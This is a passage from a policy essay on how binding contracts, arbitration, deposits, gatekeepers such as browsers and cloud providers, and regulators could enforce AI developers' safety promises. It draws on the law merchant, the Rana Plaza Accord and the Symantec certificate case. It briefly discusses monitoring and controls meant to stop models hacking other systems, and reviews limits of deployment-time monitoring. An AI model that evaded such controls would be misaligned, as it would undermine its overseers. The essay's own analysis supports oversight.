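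The charge is weakest against a pact that limits only its own members. If the leaders slow down, a small laboratory that does not can catch up, as the outsider in the worked example gained 7. Customers might pay more or wait longer for better models, but a new competitor would find it easier to enter the market.

A test that every developer must pass would burden a small laboratory more than a large one. If the test cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its yearly revenue on it, while a laboratory with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent. The companies that design the test could also choose one that suits their own models, or use it to learn about a rival's product before its launch. A law based on their test would extend these problems to laboratories that had never joined the pact.

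Membership can exclude rivals in another way if it comes with valuable benefits. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations exclusive access to the Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in important infrastructure. An article in ProMarket, cited by aicentral, argued that this could violate the Sherman Act. Safety is a good reason to restrict a powerful hacking tool, but members also get a better model than their competitors can buy.

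Shared ownership among the leading companies makes suspicion more reasonable. Google would help run the Standards Authority while owning a large stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft holds about 27 per cent of OpenAI as well as shares in Anthropic. These investors may prefer a market in which none of their companies has to spend heavily to overtake another.

A pact could answer much of this criticism by exempting laboratories whose models fall below a stated level of danger, charging members according to their revenue, publishing every test in advance, and giving smaller laboratories some of the votes. But a small company with a dangerous model would still have to meet the same standard as everyone else, and if it failed, it would want someone other than its competitors to hear its appeal.

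## Contracts that name their own arbitrator and penalty

A medieval merchant who sold bad cloth at a fair could be gone before the buyer unrolled it. Merchants took such disputes to private judges, some of them local officials and some merchants, who applied a shared commercial code called the law merchant. The judges could order a seller to pay, but they could not seize his property once he had left for home. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked why merchants obeyed these judges anyway. Unlike the guild model, in which a ruler might cheat the merchants, this case concerns merchants who might cheat one another.

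### One round under the law merchant

In the model, traders are paired in every period with someone they have never met. If both are honest, each earns 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade, neither earns anything. Nobody can see what happens in other people's trades, so without a judge, a cheat's next partner would know nothing about him, and everyone would cheat.

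A judge who keeps records can change this. Suppose that cheating earns 2, looking up a partner's record costs 0.2, and making a complaint costs 0.5. One round then goes as follows:

1. Each trader pays 0.2 to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. If both have asked and both records are clean, they trade honestly. Otherwise they do not trade.
3. A trader whose partner cheated him can complain, but only if he asked about the partner first.
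4. The judge, who in the basic model is honest and always discovers the truth, awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force him to pay.
6. If he refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment and tells anyone who asks about him later.

Traders pay to look up records because a trader who skips this step gives up his right to complain. No partner will then deal honestly with him, so he earns nothing. Each trader looks up records to protect himself, but the lookups also keep the whole market informed about who has cheated.

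A cheat who pays the judgment can go on earning 0.8 per period after the query fee. At a discount factor of 0.9, this future income is worth 7.2, so he will pay any judgment up to that amount. The judgment must also be at least 1, or he would still profit from cheating, and at least 0.5, or the victim would not bother to complain. A judgment of 8 would work less well than one of 2, because the cheat would refuse to pay it, and a victim who expected this would stay silent. Milgrom and colleagues state the general condition as

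(1 − Q)·d/(1 − d) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of (α − 1) and f(C).

Here Q is the price of a query, C is the cost of a complaint, and α is the gain from cheating. The term f(J) is what a cheat gives up to pay a judgment of J, including anything lost in transferring the money. If the discount factor in the example fell to 0.5, a cheat would pay at most 0.8, and no judgment would work.

The system can work under difficult conditions. In one of the paper's examples, cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade, a query costs a third of the honest profit, and half of any payment is lost on the way to the victim. A complaint costs 3, so the cheat has to pay 6 for the victim to break even on the complaint. At a discount factor of 0.9, he is just willing to pay that much.

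A dishonest judge might, for example, threaten to report a false debt unless a trader pays a bribe. In one version of the model, a trader who pays once expects the judge to keep demanding more, so he refuses and stays away for that round. The judge then loses a fee and gains nothing. The paper suggests that it would be harder to stop a judge from taking money to hide a real unpaid judgment, and it does not solve that problem. This second kind of bribery is more worrying for AI, because a developer with a bad record could afford to pay a lot.

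The Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade around 1200, partly inspired the model but are imperfect evidence for it. Merchants there did not have to check each other's records, because the fairs refused entry to anyone with an unpaid judgment. The authorities could also imprison a merchant caught cheating at the fair. The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie later argued that the fairs depended on public courts far more than the model suggests. The fairs therefore show that exclusion can help enforce a court's judgments, but not that it can replace the court.

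### When a bad record is not enough

The cheat in the model is one small trader among many, and the others can manage without him. A dominant developer, however, could leave a judgment unpaid and keep most of its customers. If only a tenth of its future profit depended on a clean record, the most it would pay to clear that record would fall from 7.2 to 0.72, which is less than the 1 it gained by cheating.

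Suppose the developer had deposited 0.28 with the judge before trading. The judge could hand over the deposit without the developer's consent, and the developer would be just willing to pay the remaining 0.72. A deposit can therefore make up for customers who will not leave. If no customers would leave, the deposit would have to cover the whole penalty.

### The contract after Rana Plaza

The best-known modern attempt to write such an agreement followed the collapse of Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories. Cracks appeared in the building on 23 April 2013. Managers ordered workers back inside the next morning, and the building fell, killing more than 1,100 people. Bangladesh had safety laws but few inspectors to enforce them, and many factory owners sat in its parliament. Auditors working under Western companies' voluntary codes had visited factories in the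 building but had not examined its structure.

Within weeks, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the programme covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. Engineers inspected each factory's structure, wiring and fire protection, then published their findings with a schedule of repairs. If a factory refused to make the repairs, no signatory could buy from it. The brands also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, for example through loans or better prices.

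The signatories agreed in advance how to settle disputes with each other. A complaint went first to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take it to arbitration, where a private judge or panel chosen under the contract makes a binding decision.

In 2016 two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had let suppliers miss repair deadlines and had not helped pay for the repairs. In September 2017 the tribunal allowed the cases to proceed, and by January 2018 both brands had settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories.

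The cases gave the unions a result they could not have obtained by complaining to a Bangladeshi inspector. But the cases took more than a year, which would be far too slow for a promise about testing an AI model before release. The public also never learned which brands were involved, so shoppers and investors could not react by avoiding them. A judge under the law merchant relied on that kind of reaction, telling other traders who had not paid.

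No court had to enforce an award, because both cases settled. If a brand had lost and refused to pay, the unions could have asked a court in its home country to enforce the award under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that requires more than 170 countries to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with few exceptions. The Accord thus relied on courts abroad that were stronger than Bangladesh's, but it could not avoid the Bangladeshi courts altogether. After a factory went to court there, judges threatened to end the Accord's local operations, and in 2020 a council of factory owners, brands and unions took over its inspections.

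### What the Accord achieved

By spring 2018, factories had corrected about 85 per cent of the hazards found in their first inspections, and by 2020 more than 90 per cent, according to the Accord's own count. This is impressive for an industry with such a poor record, though most factories missed their original deadlines.

Arbitration may not be the only reason factories made repairs. North American companies including Walmart and Gap set up their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no right to take its members to arbitration. The Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs by the end of 2018. This suggests that inspections and the threat of losing orders led to many of the repairs. It does not prove that arbitration was unnecessary, because some factories belonged to both programmes and both programmes worked under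 intense public pressure after the collapse.

The Accord's effect is also hard to isolate in independent research on workers. The economists Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath compared garment workers with other workers and found that conditions in the garment industry improved after the collapse. But their estimate includes the effects of everything else that changed, such as a higher minimum wage. In Laura Boudreau's randomised trial in 84 factories that supplied Alliance members, stricter enforcement of a law on factory safety committees produced small improvements in physical safety. The trial is stronger evidence that buyers can enforce a neglected law, but it covers only one part of the Alliance, the Accord's rival programme.

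Factory owners most often complained that they paid for most of the repairs while foreign brands took the credit. Mark Anner, who studies labour relations, found that the prices buyers paid to Bangladeshi factories fell 13 per cent between the collapse and 2018. Unions complained that the Accord did nothing about low wages. It also missed many subcontractors, and in the factories it covered, inspectors checked only what the programme listed. Boilers were not on the list in July 2017, when one exploded at a covered factory and killed 13 people.

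### A contract for one AI release

The invented developer that skipped a month of outside testing could have signed a contract like this:

In one possible contract, the parties are the developer, an association of its customers, and a nonprofit that represents people who do not buy its products. The association and the nonprofit may each bring a claim. Nobody outside the company may use a new model, under any label, until an inspector has had the version intended for release for 30 days and has completed the tests listed in the contract. The inspector may read test records and interview staff in private. The developer may remove trade secrets from the inspector's report, but not the conclusion about whether it kept the contract. The contract names an arbitrator, who must rule within ten days of a claim and publish the ruling. An independent bank holds the developer's deposit and pays it out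 when the arbitrator says so, and the developer must replace the money within 30 days. The inspector may delay a release for up to seven days. Only the arbitrator may extend the delay, and the developer may appeal at once.

The contract includes a nonprofit because customers might be pleased to get an untested model early and so might not complain. Under the Accord, unions had an obvious reason to bring claims because they had members inside the factories. The people an untested model might harm have no such organisation, so the parties would have to choose one and pay its costs. Otherwise a claimant might win a case and still end up poorer, and in the law merchant model nobody complains under those conditions.

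An inspector who makes a breach easier to prove reduces the deposit needed. In the earlier example, the penalty had to be at least 134 because the other side had only a 50 per cent chance of proving the breach. If an inspector inside the company raised that chance to 80 per cent, a deposit of 84 would be enough. The evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the access required, but their reported terms don't include a deposit or the power to delay a release.

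The deposit also means that a slow court hurts the developer instead of the customers. The bank can pay as soon as the arbitrator rules, so the developer has to sue to get the money back, rather than the customers having to sue for it while the developer sells the model. The developer could still ask a judge to freeze the payment first, and would probably argue that the sum was an unlawful penalty. American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum far above any reasonable estimate of the claimant's loss, and a customer may have no loss that it can prove. English courts are more flexible and ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in the promise, so the choice of law could matter as much as the choice of arbitrator.

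The inspector's power to delay a release depends on the penalty for ignoring it, because a contract cannot physically stop a developer from releasing a model. A release is public, so the inspector would almost certainly notice a violation. If launching 30 days early is worth 60 to the developer, or 2 a day, then deducting slightly more than 2 from its deposit for each day would remove the gain. A secret training run is much harder to detect, so deterring one would require either a larger deposit or an inspector with access to the company's computing records.

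### A version that the developer need not sign

In the Bangladesh Accord, buyers promised unions that they would drop factories that failed to make repairs. The factory owners did not sign it. Large AI customers could similarly promise a nonprofit that they would suspend purchases from any developer that released a model without the agreed tests. If one customer quietly renewed its contract with that developer in return for a discount, the nonprofit could take the customer to arbitration and claim its deposit, which would give the coalition the penalty it needs against side deals.

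A clothing brand could usually drop a Bangladeshi factory without much trouble because it had thousands of others to choose from, but dropping a dominant AI developer could mean rebuilding a hospital's software. Customers would need to arrange a second supplier before they signed. They might prefer to promise only not to adopt the untested model, and keep using the older ones. That promise would be much easier to keep and would still reduce what the developer gained by launching early.

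### From publication to contract to law

A developer could start without a contract. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. First, a company publishes who can stop a model's release, who can overrule that person, and how long it spends building each model compared with checking it. It can do this alone. Next, a contract gives someone outside the company the power to stop certain actions. Finally, a law applies the arrangement to companies that would never sign such a contract.

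To pass the first stage, a company's answer must include a named person, a date, and a number that somebody else can measure. It must also either describe a stop that the company has used or tested, or admit that it has not done so. "We have not yet stopped anything" would meet this last requirement, but a description of the company's safety culture would not.

In the second stage, the outside supervisor could halt three kinds of action: training above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, and letting agents work outside a closed test environment. A concern would go first to a named manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. All the participating laboratories would pay the supervisors through a shared fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor directly. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want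 a record of each time the supervisor decided not to act. They cite the Swiss regulator FINMA, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The paper's precedent for moving from contract to law is the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its own members before the United States had a central bank. It published its findings and could suspend or expel a bank that failed its examination. Government later took over this work. The paper lists fifty similar older mechanisms and argues that nearly all began with one simple rule. But it says these cases were chosen as illustrations, and such a list can easily leave out first steps that failed. Three of its authors also work on tools for the kind of record-keeping it recommends.

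Western brands had published codes of conduct and paid for audits for years before the Rana Plaza factory collapse, but this first stage did not lead smoothly to a contract. Publication can even delay a contract by persuading people that someone is already dealing with the problem, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge.

They also admit that a contract "binds least when it matters most". A laboratory facing an order to stop years of work could withdraw, restructure itself, or move the work abroad. The draft above would need a clause that kept the deposit at risk for perhaps a year after the developer gave notice, and applied the same duties to any company that took over its models. Even then, a developer that expected an enormous gain could choose to forfeit the deposit, which is the best argument for eventually turning the contract into a law.

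### What the White House accord promises

President Trump signed the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* describes four layers of protection. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

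The table compares the accord with the Bangladesh agreement on the terms that a binding contract would need.

| Term | Bangladesh Accord | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who can bring a claim | Brands and unions | Nobody |
| Duty | Make listed repairs by published dates, or lose the signatories' orders | Have "robust" controls and have others check them |
| Inspector | Engineers working for the Accord, who published their findings | An auditor or evaluator that works with the company and reports to its board |
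| Arbitrator | A joint committee, then a tribunal | None |
| Money held in advance | None, though brands paid annual fees | None |
| Stop | Brands had to stop buying, and a government panel could close a dangerous building | None that an outsider can trigger |

News reports overstate the accord when they say it "mandates" these measures. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments, points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would replace these words with "will" or "shall". The accord uses "will" when the companies agree to hold regular meetings about safety standards. This criticism is mostly fair, but it omits the accord's final sentence, quoted in The Western Journal's *White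 House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which says the companies "are committed to doing this". That sentence is the best starting point for accusing a company of breaking its word.

The accuser would still have trouble showing a breach. The most specific promise is to have controls that ensure models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways". If a developer's agents broke into another company's systems, the developer could say that its controls were robust and had failed for the first time. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the text sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and does not specify what an auditor must test. It still considers the outside audit the most interesting part, because other industries have long accepted that managers should not be the only people who check their own controls.

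Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the accord should give people more confidence in the technology. That would be more convincing if the public could read the auditors' conclusions, but none of the four layers requires a company to publish them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. This is a good question, although her company sells this kind of assurance and so she has an interest in accreditation rules that favour established firms. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, calls the accord in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered.

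On 3 December, the signatories agreed to deadlines for hiring auditors and putting controls in place, which made the accord easier to check. Each company could now publish its list of tests and the names of its auditor and the director who leads the board committee, without further negotiation. This would bring the accord close to the first stage in "Who Can Say No?". Adding a claimant, an arbitrator and a deposit would require a different agreement, and the companies have shown no sign of wanting one.

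### Why a dominant developer might sign

A binding contract takes away a developer's freedom to break its word when that is profitable. In the running example, that freedom is worth 60 on the one occasion when a rival is about to launch. But a promise that is expensive to break may win the developer customers. If each new customer is worth 1 per period, starting next period, seven of them are worth 63 in total, slightly more than the 60 the developer gave up.

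These customers would probably be organisations that have to defend their decisions to others. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a hospital answers to its patients and a bank to its regulator, so each can adopt AI only as fast as it can show who checked the system. The first developer that helps them do this should therefore sell more. They accept that this will happen only if buyers ask for evidence and act on it. There is little sign so far that buyers will pay more for a developer with a binding promise, perhaps because no developer has offered them one.

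The deposit should worry an honest developer much less than a dishonest one. If the arbitrator wrongly ruled against one release in a hundred, a deposit of 84 would cost a developer that always kept its promise less than 1 per release on average. A developer that planned to skip the tests would expect to lose about 60. A developer's willingness to sign therefore gives customers some evidence that it intends to test. A press release doesn't, because a company with no intention of testing could publish the same one.

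A developer might also sign to bind its rivals. The contract could be written, like a conditional pledge, to take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed. Or a developer might sign because it expects a law and would prefer terms it had helped write. The White House accord already allows for governments later turning its measures into law.

Fear is probably the strongest motive for signing, and it may not last. In 2012 unions and campaigners had a draft safety agreement for Bangladesh that would take effect once four companies joined. Only two did, the American clothing company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo. A year later, dozens of brands signed an expanded version within weeks of the Rana Plaza factory collapse. The attack on Hugging Face frightened AI companies too, but when their leaders met at the White House two months later, the document before them named no arbitrator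 or penalty. Campaigners who want a binding contract should draft one, and find a bank and an arbitrator willing to serve, before the next serious accident.

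## Exclusion by companies that control access to the market

A gatekeeper is a company that can shut another company out of a market by refusing it access to resources or services such as chips, cloud computing, app stores or browsers. A binding contract needs the developer, or many of its customers, to sign it, but a gatekeeper can act without their agreement.

In the running example, fourteen customers must leave permanently to deter a breach that is worth 60 to the developer and that outsiders have a 50 per cent chance of proving. Suppose the developer reaches 40 of its customers, each worth 1 per period, through a single app store. If the store removes the app after a proven breach, the developer loses 40 per period, whether or not those customers agree. If the store threatens to remove the app for four periods, the developer can expect to lose about 62 on average from a breach, slightly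 more than the 60 it gains.

The developer also has to persuade only one company. If the store earns 4 per period from the app, the developer could offer it several times that amount to overlook misconduct. A gatekeeper therefore needs its own reasons to be strict. Browser makers have had such reasons, and have twice driven a large company out of a market.

### What a web certificate does

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a small file confirming that its operator controls that web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files after checking the applicant. Each browser keeps a list of authorities it trusts and shows a full-page warning if a site's certificate comes from anyone else. A criminal with a wrongly issued certificate could intercept a connection and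 pose as the bank.

A website cannot choose which browser its visitors use, so it needs a certificate that every major browser accepts. The maker of one major browser can therefore ruin a certificate authority's business by removing the authority from the browser's list of trusted issuers.

Symantec, a security company, was among the largest certificate authorities. In January 2015 it accounted for more than 30 per cent of valid certificates, according to a Google proposal reproduced in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017). Its share then fell, but its certificates still made up 42 per cent of those that Firefox checked. That figure overstates its share of websites because it counts busy sites more often. Symantec (2017) claimed to secure more than 80 per cent of the world's e-commerce transactions.

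### How public logs exposed Symantec

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that anyone can search for certificates that should not exist. In 2015 Symantec admitted issuing 23 test certificates for web addresses belonging to Google, Opera and three other organisations without their knowledge. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google then found several more in the logs within minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016.

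On 19 January 2017 an independent researcher posted a list of suspicious certificates on a public forum run by Mozilla, which makes Firefox (Ayer 2017, *Misissued/Suspicious Symantec Certificates*). Four were for example.com, whose owner told him it had not authorised them. Others named an organisation called "test" in "test, Korea". The example.com certificates dated from July 2016, just after the logging rule took effect, so that rule, which was Google's remedy for the first breach, probably helped to expose the second.

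Symantec replied within two hours. Two days later it said that a partner, the Korean firm CrossCert, had issued the certificates in its name. The investigation confirmed 127 wrongly issued certificates, but Google put the number at 30,000 or more. According to iTnews' *Symantec slams Google's TLS cert penalty measures*, Symantec called Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading".

Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* explains most of the gap. CrossCert had issued more than 10,000 certificates and three other partners more than 20,000, and Symantec had supervised all four poorly. The larger figure counts all the certificates whose checks nobody could rely on, not just the 127 proven errors. Google was wrong to describe them all as wrongly issued, but a browser has to decide whether to trust each certificate, and far more than 127 were doubtful.

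### An argument in public

Mozilla published a list of Symantec's alleged failures with the company's reply to each, and crossed out two after Symantec answered. Mozilla also conceded that it had not objected when Symantec submitted troubling audit reports for 2015, so it could not fairly punish the company for those reports alone. Symantec could see the evidence against it and sometimes dispute it successfully, an opportunity that few critics of AI developers have offered those companies.

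In March 2017 Google proposed to stop accepting Symantec's longer-lasting certificates over six releases of its Chrome browser. Symantec replied that banks, hospitals and government agencies had built its certificates into devices and phone apps, and that some would need years just to plan a replacement. It offered extra outside audits instead. It also said that large organisations rarely let their staff join public debates about security. Symantec had an interest in saying this, but an open forum does favour people whose employers let them speak.

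Google announced its final plan on 27 July, after debating the proposal in a public process normally used for changes to Chrome. It skipped that process's formal approval and treated the matter as a decision about its own product, so participants could influence Google but not overrule it.

Mozilla then asked participants in its own forum whether Firefox should act sooner than Chrome. Several wanted a date in 2017, partly because they thought Symantec should not benefit from dragging out the process. J.C. Jones replied that some websites would then work in Chrome but fail in Firefox for more than five months, and that users would need an explanation. Mozilla eventually settled on a date close to Google's. Even a gatekeeper can be reluctant to act alone, because users tend to blame the browser when a page will not open.

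### Withdrawing trust in stages

Chrome withdrew trust in three steps, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* and Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) describe.

| Chrome version | Symantec certificates it stopped accepting | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | Those its old systems issued after 1 December 2017 | Customers could by then get new ones from DigiCert, another authority |
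| 66, April 2018 | Those issued before 1 June 2016 | These came before compulsory logging and carried the most risk |
| 70, October 2018 | Nearly all the rest from its old systems | Website owners had had more than a year to replace them |

Google also avoided setting deadlines at the end of the year, when many companies stop making changes to their websites. Even so, Mozilla reported in *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* that well over 1 per cent of the million most popular sites still used the certificates, which DigiCert was replacing free of charge. Mozilla postponed its own last step to avoid showing warnings to so many users.

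Symantec left the business long before then. On 2 August 2017, six days after Google's final decision, it agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million in cash and roughly 30 per cent of DigiCert's shares. Reuters' *Symantec Plans to Sell This Business for Nearly $1 Billion* (2017) described the sale as a way out of the feud with Google. Symantec had bought the core of the business for $1.28 billion in 2010, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*. It may not have lost money on the purchase, depending on what the DigiCert shares were worth, but thousands of website owners who had done nothing wrong had to replace their certificates early.

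Google took six months from Ayer's post to reach a decision, and 21 months to complete the withdrawal. That was faster than Musk's suit against OpenAI, but it would still be too slow to affect an AI model that its developer replaces within a year.

### Entrust, seven years later

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, another long-established authority. Google's written policy requires an authority to bring users more value than risk. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of broken rules and unkept promises to improve, but did not cite any attack on users.

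Entrust disputed very little of this. Wilkinson (2024), writing for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, said the company had misread the industry's rules and issued faulty certificates as a result. It had then given customers extra time to replace them, although the rules required it to cancel them within five days.

By then, Google also had a less disruptive way to withdraw trust. A public log timestamps each certificate it records, and Chrome rejected only Entrust certificates with timestamps after 11 November 2024. Older ones worked until they expired, so Entrust's customers, unlike Symantec's, did not have to replace working certificates early. Apple and Mozilla set cut-off dates later the same month, according to DigiCert, which was competing for Entrust's customers. Entrust (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had sold its public certificate business to another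 authority, Sectigo.

The two cases show that browsers can remove a certificate authority that breaks the rules. They are weaker evidence that the threat of removal makes authorities follow the rules, because Entrust's six years of failures began around the time browsers were removing Symantec, which Entrust must have known about.

### What made it work

Four things helped the browsers, and AI gatekeepers would need something similar:

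- A public log let a stranger find the bad certificates without Symantec's permission, and let everyone else check his findings.
- The industry had written detailed rules beforehand, so the argument was mostly about facts and penalties.
- The browsers had a switch. They could reject one company's certificates through a routine update, and could choose which ones by date.
- Refusal cost the browsers little. They did not depend on Symantec for income, and websites could buy certificates elsewhere.

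The table applies these criteria to four kinds of AI gatekeeper. The entries are rough judgements for the case where a developer has promised to complete outside tests before a release.

| Gatekeeper | Public log | Written rules | Switch | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | No public record of what each chip trains | Sales contracts, which need not mention testing | Can stop deliveries, but not chips already installed | A very large customer, unless others are waiting for the chips |
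| Cloud providers | Detailed records, but private | Terms of use, mostly about customers' misuse | Can suspend an account | Potentially billions of dollars a year |
| App stores | Anyone can see the app, but not the tests behind it | Published rules for apps | Can remove an app, but not the web version | Small for most apps, larger for a popular one |
| Model-hosting sites | Anyone can see the files and when they appeared | Terms for uploads | Can delete a page, but not copies that people have downloaded | Small |

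Cloud providers look the most powerful of these companies. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews proposals for cloud providers to check who their customers are, keep records and enforce rules. He rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models once they are in use, and finds that fifteen use technology already in commercial operation. But he concludes that they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. None would be adequate against a highly capable state. Monitoring individual requests also raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not.

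These tools would mostly show how people use a model and would not show whether its developer completed a promised month of testing. A cloud provider might know that a developer was running tests on its machines, but it would usually need the developer's help to identify the tests and confirm that they finished.

Model-hosting sites come closest to keeping a public log, but they matter least to the leading developers, which do not publish their best models for download. When developers do publish a model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy even after the hosting site deletes the original. Ansari cites research arguing that capable open models make control through a few large suppliers partly obsolete.

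### One browser, or every cloud

A single refusal is also less likely to shut out an AI developer than a certificate issuer. Websites need certificates that every major browser accepts, whereas a developer generally needs only one willing cloud provider. If Amazon turned it away, it could go to Microsoft, Google or SpaceX, and the refusal would shut it out only if they all joined in. The cloud companies would then face the same problem as a coalition of customers, along with the legal risks of an agreement among competitors.

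A single cloud provider's refusal could still hurt a developer, because moving a large training run takes time and a rival supplier may have no spare machines. The provider has more power in a shortage, when it also loses the least revenue by refusing one developer because another customer will take the capacity.

App stores are closer to browsers. Someone with an iPhone normally gets apps from Apple's store and can't use Google's instead. In January 2026 Apple and Google received appeals to remove Grok, xAI's chatbot, from their stores. Campaigners then have to persuade two companies instead of thousands of customers. But removing an app mainly stops new downloads, and people can still open Grok in a web browser.

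Apple and Google both had conflicts of interest in deciding whether to remove Grok from their app stores. Google's chatbot, Gemini, competes with Grok, and xAI was suing Apple at the time over Apple's ChatGPT deal with OpenAI. Even if Apple had good reasons to remove Grok, removing it could have looked like an attempt to help a partner or retaliate for the lawsuit.

A store could avoid some of this suspicion by enforcing a rule that requires very little judgement. Outside testers could record in a public log when they received the final version of a model and when they finished testing it. An app store could then refuse to list any new model unless the two dates were at least 30 days apart. Older models would stay available, as Entrust's older certificates did, so nobody would lose a service they already used. Anyone could compare the dates to check whether the store applied the same rule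 to its own models. A developer could still pick lenient testers, or bypass the store by selling the model directly to businesses.

### Who restrains the gatekeeper

Many AI gatekeepers would damage their own investments by punishing a developer. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, all own shares in Anthropic, and a supplier that cut it off would also risk losing its part of the billions Anthropic spends on computing. Browser makers had nothing comparable at stake when they acted against Symantec.

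The same companies compete with other developers, so they have a reason to be strict with rivals and lenient with partners. Even the browser makers had some stake in their decisions. In Chrome's last step against Symantec, Google exempted a few independently run certificate authorities that operated under Symantec's name. Mozilla's records list Google and Apple as the only companies left in the programme for such authorities, so the exemption probably covered Google's own certificates. The exemption was defensible because outside auditors had examined these authorities, but Google was still deciding on an exception that would benefit it.

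Gatekeepers are also dominant, unelected companies. Google helped investigate Symantec, judged the evidence, chose the penalty and carried it out. Mozilla was an independent check in principle, but Markham told the forum that Mozilla would adopt Google's date unless it decided otherwise within days. Published rules, public reasons and long notice made this power easier to accept. A cloud provider that suspended a developer under a private contract would not have to offer any of these.

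A developer can also control access to the market, because other companies build products on its models. After SpaceX bought Cursor, an AI coding tool, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed a cut-off date of 12 November. SpaceX also owns xAI, so OpenAI would otherwise have kept supplying a direct rival's product. The change of owner prompted the decision, but no public rule had set out in advance which owners would be acceptable. Before a software company joins a campaign against a developer whose models it relies on, it has to consider whether it could survive losing access to those models.

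## What regulators can do when courts are slow

Google could judge Symantec from public logs, but most of the evidence about an AI developer's conduct is on the developer's own computers. A regulator can order the company to hand some of it over, long before any court reaches a verdict. In the United States, most of this work on AI has been done by state attorneys general, the chief legal officers who enforce state laws on matters such as consumer protection and charities.

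### Powers short of a judgment

The basic tool is a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony. In August 2026, for example, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce records about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could ignore a customer who asked for the same records, but if it ignores a state, the attorney general can ask a judge to compel it to answer. That still requires a court, but the judge only has to decide whether the state may see the documents, which is much simpler than deciding whether the company broke the law.

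A regulator is in a stronger position when the developer needs its approval, because delay then hurts the developer. Delay would have a similar effect if an independent bank already held the developer's deposit.

Regulators can also give employees a safer place to report a breach, because whistleblower laws often protect people who report to a government office but not those who go to a campaigner or a journalist.

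Even a slow and uncertain fine can help private parties enforce a promise. In the running example, deterring a breach worth 60 takes fourteen customers who each threaten an expected loss of 4.5 by leaving. Suppose a regulator also has a 10 per cent chance of collecting a fine of 200 three periods later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the expected fine is equivalent to a loss of about 14.6 today (0.1 × 200 × 0.729). The customers then need to threaten only the remaining 45.4, which takes eleven of them. If the fine took ten periods to collect, it would take twelve.

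### A ladder of sanctions

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, is the best-known account of how a regulator should use such powers. It proposes a pyramid of sanctions, with the ones a regulator should use most at the bottom. The regulator starts by trying to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

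Persuasion takes few resources, and many managers will fix a problem once somebody points it out. A regulator that starts with punishment teaches even these managers to hide things and call their lawyers. But a reluctant company will listen only if it knows that harsher measures can follow. The regulator also needs measures between the mildest and the harshest. If it could only write a letter or close the company, it would almost never close one over a late safety report, and the company would know this.

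The table shows how far American officials have climbed with OpenAI.

| Step | Closest example involving OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Regular meetings with California's attorney general, agreed in October 2025 |
| Warning | A joint warning from California and Delaware in September 2025 |
| Civil penalty | California's lawsuit of November 2026, not yet decided |
| Criminal penalty | An investigation that Florida opened in April 2026 |
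| Loss of licence | None, because American developers do not need a licence |

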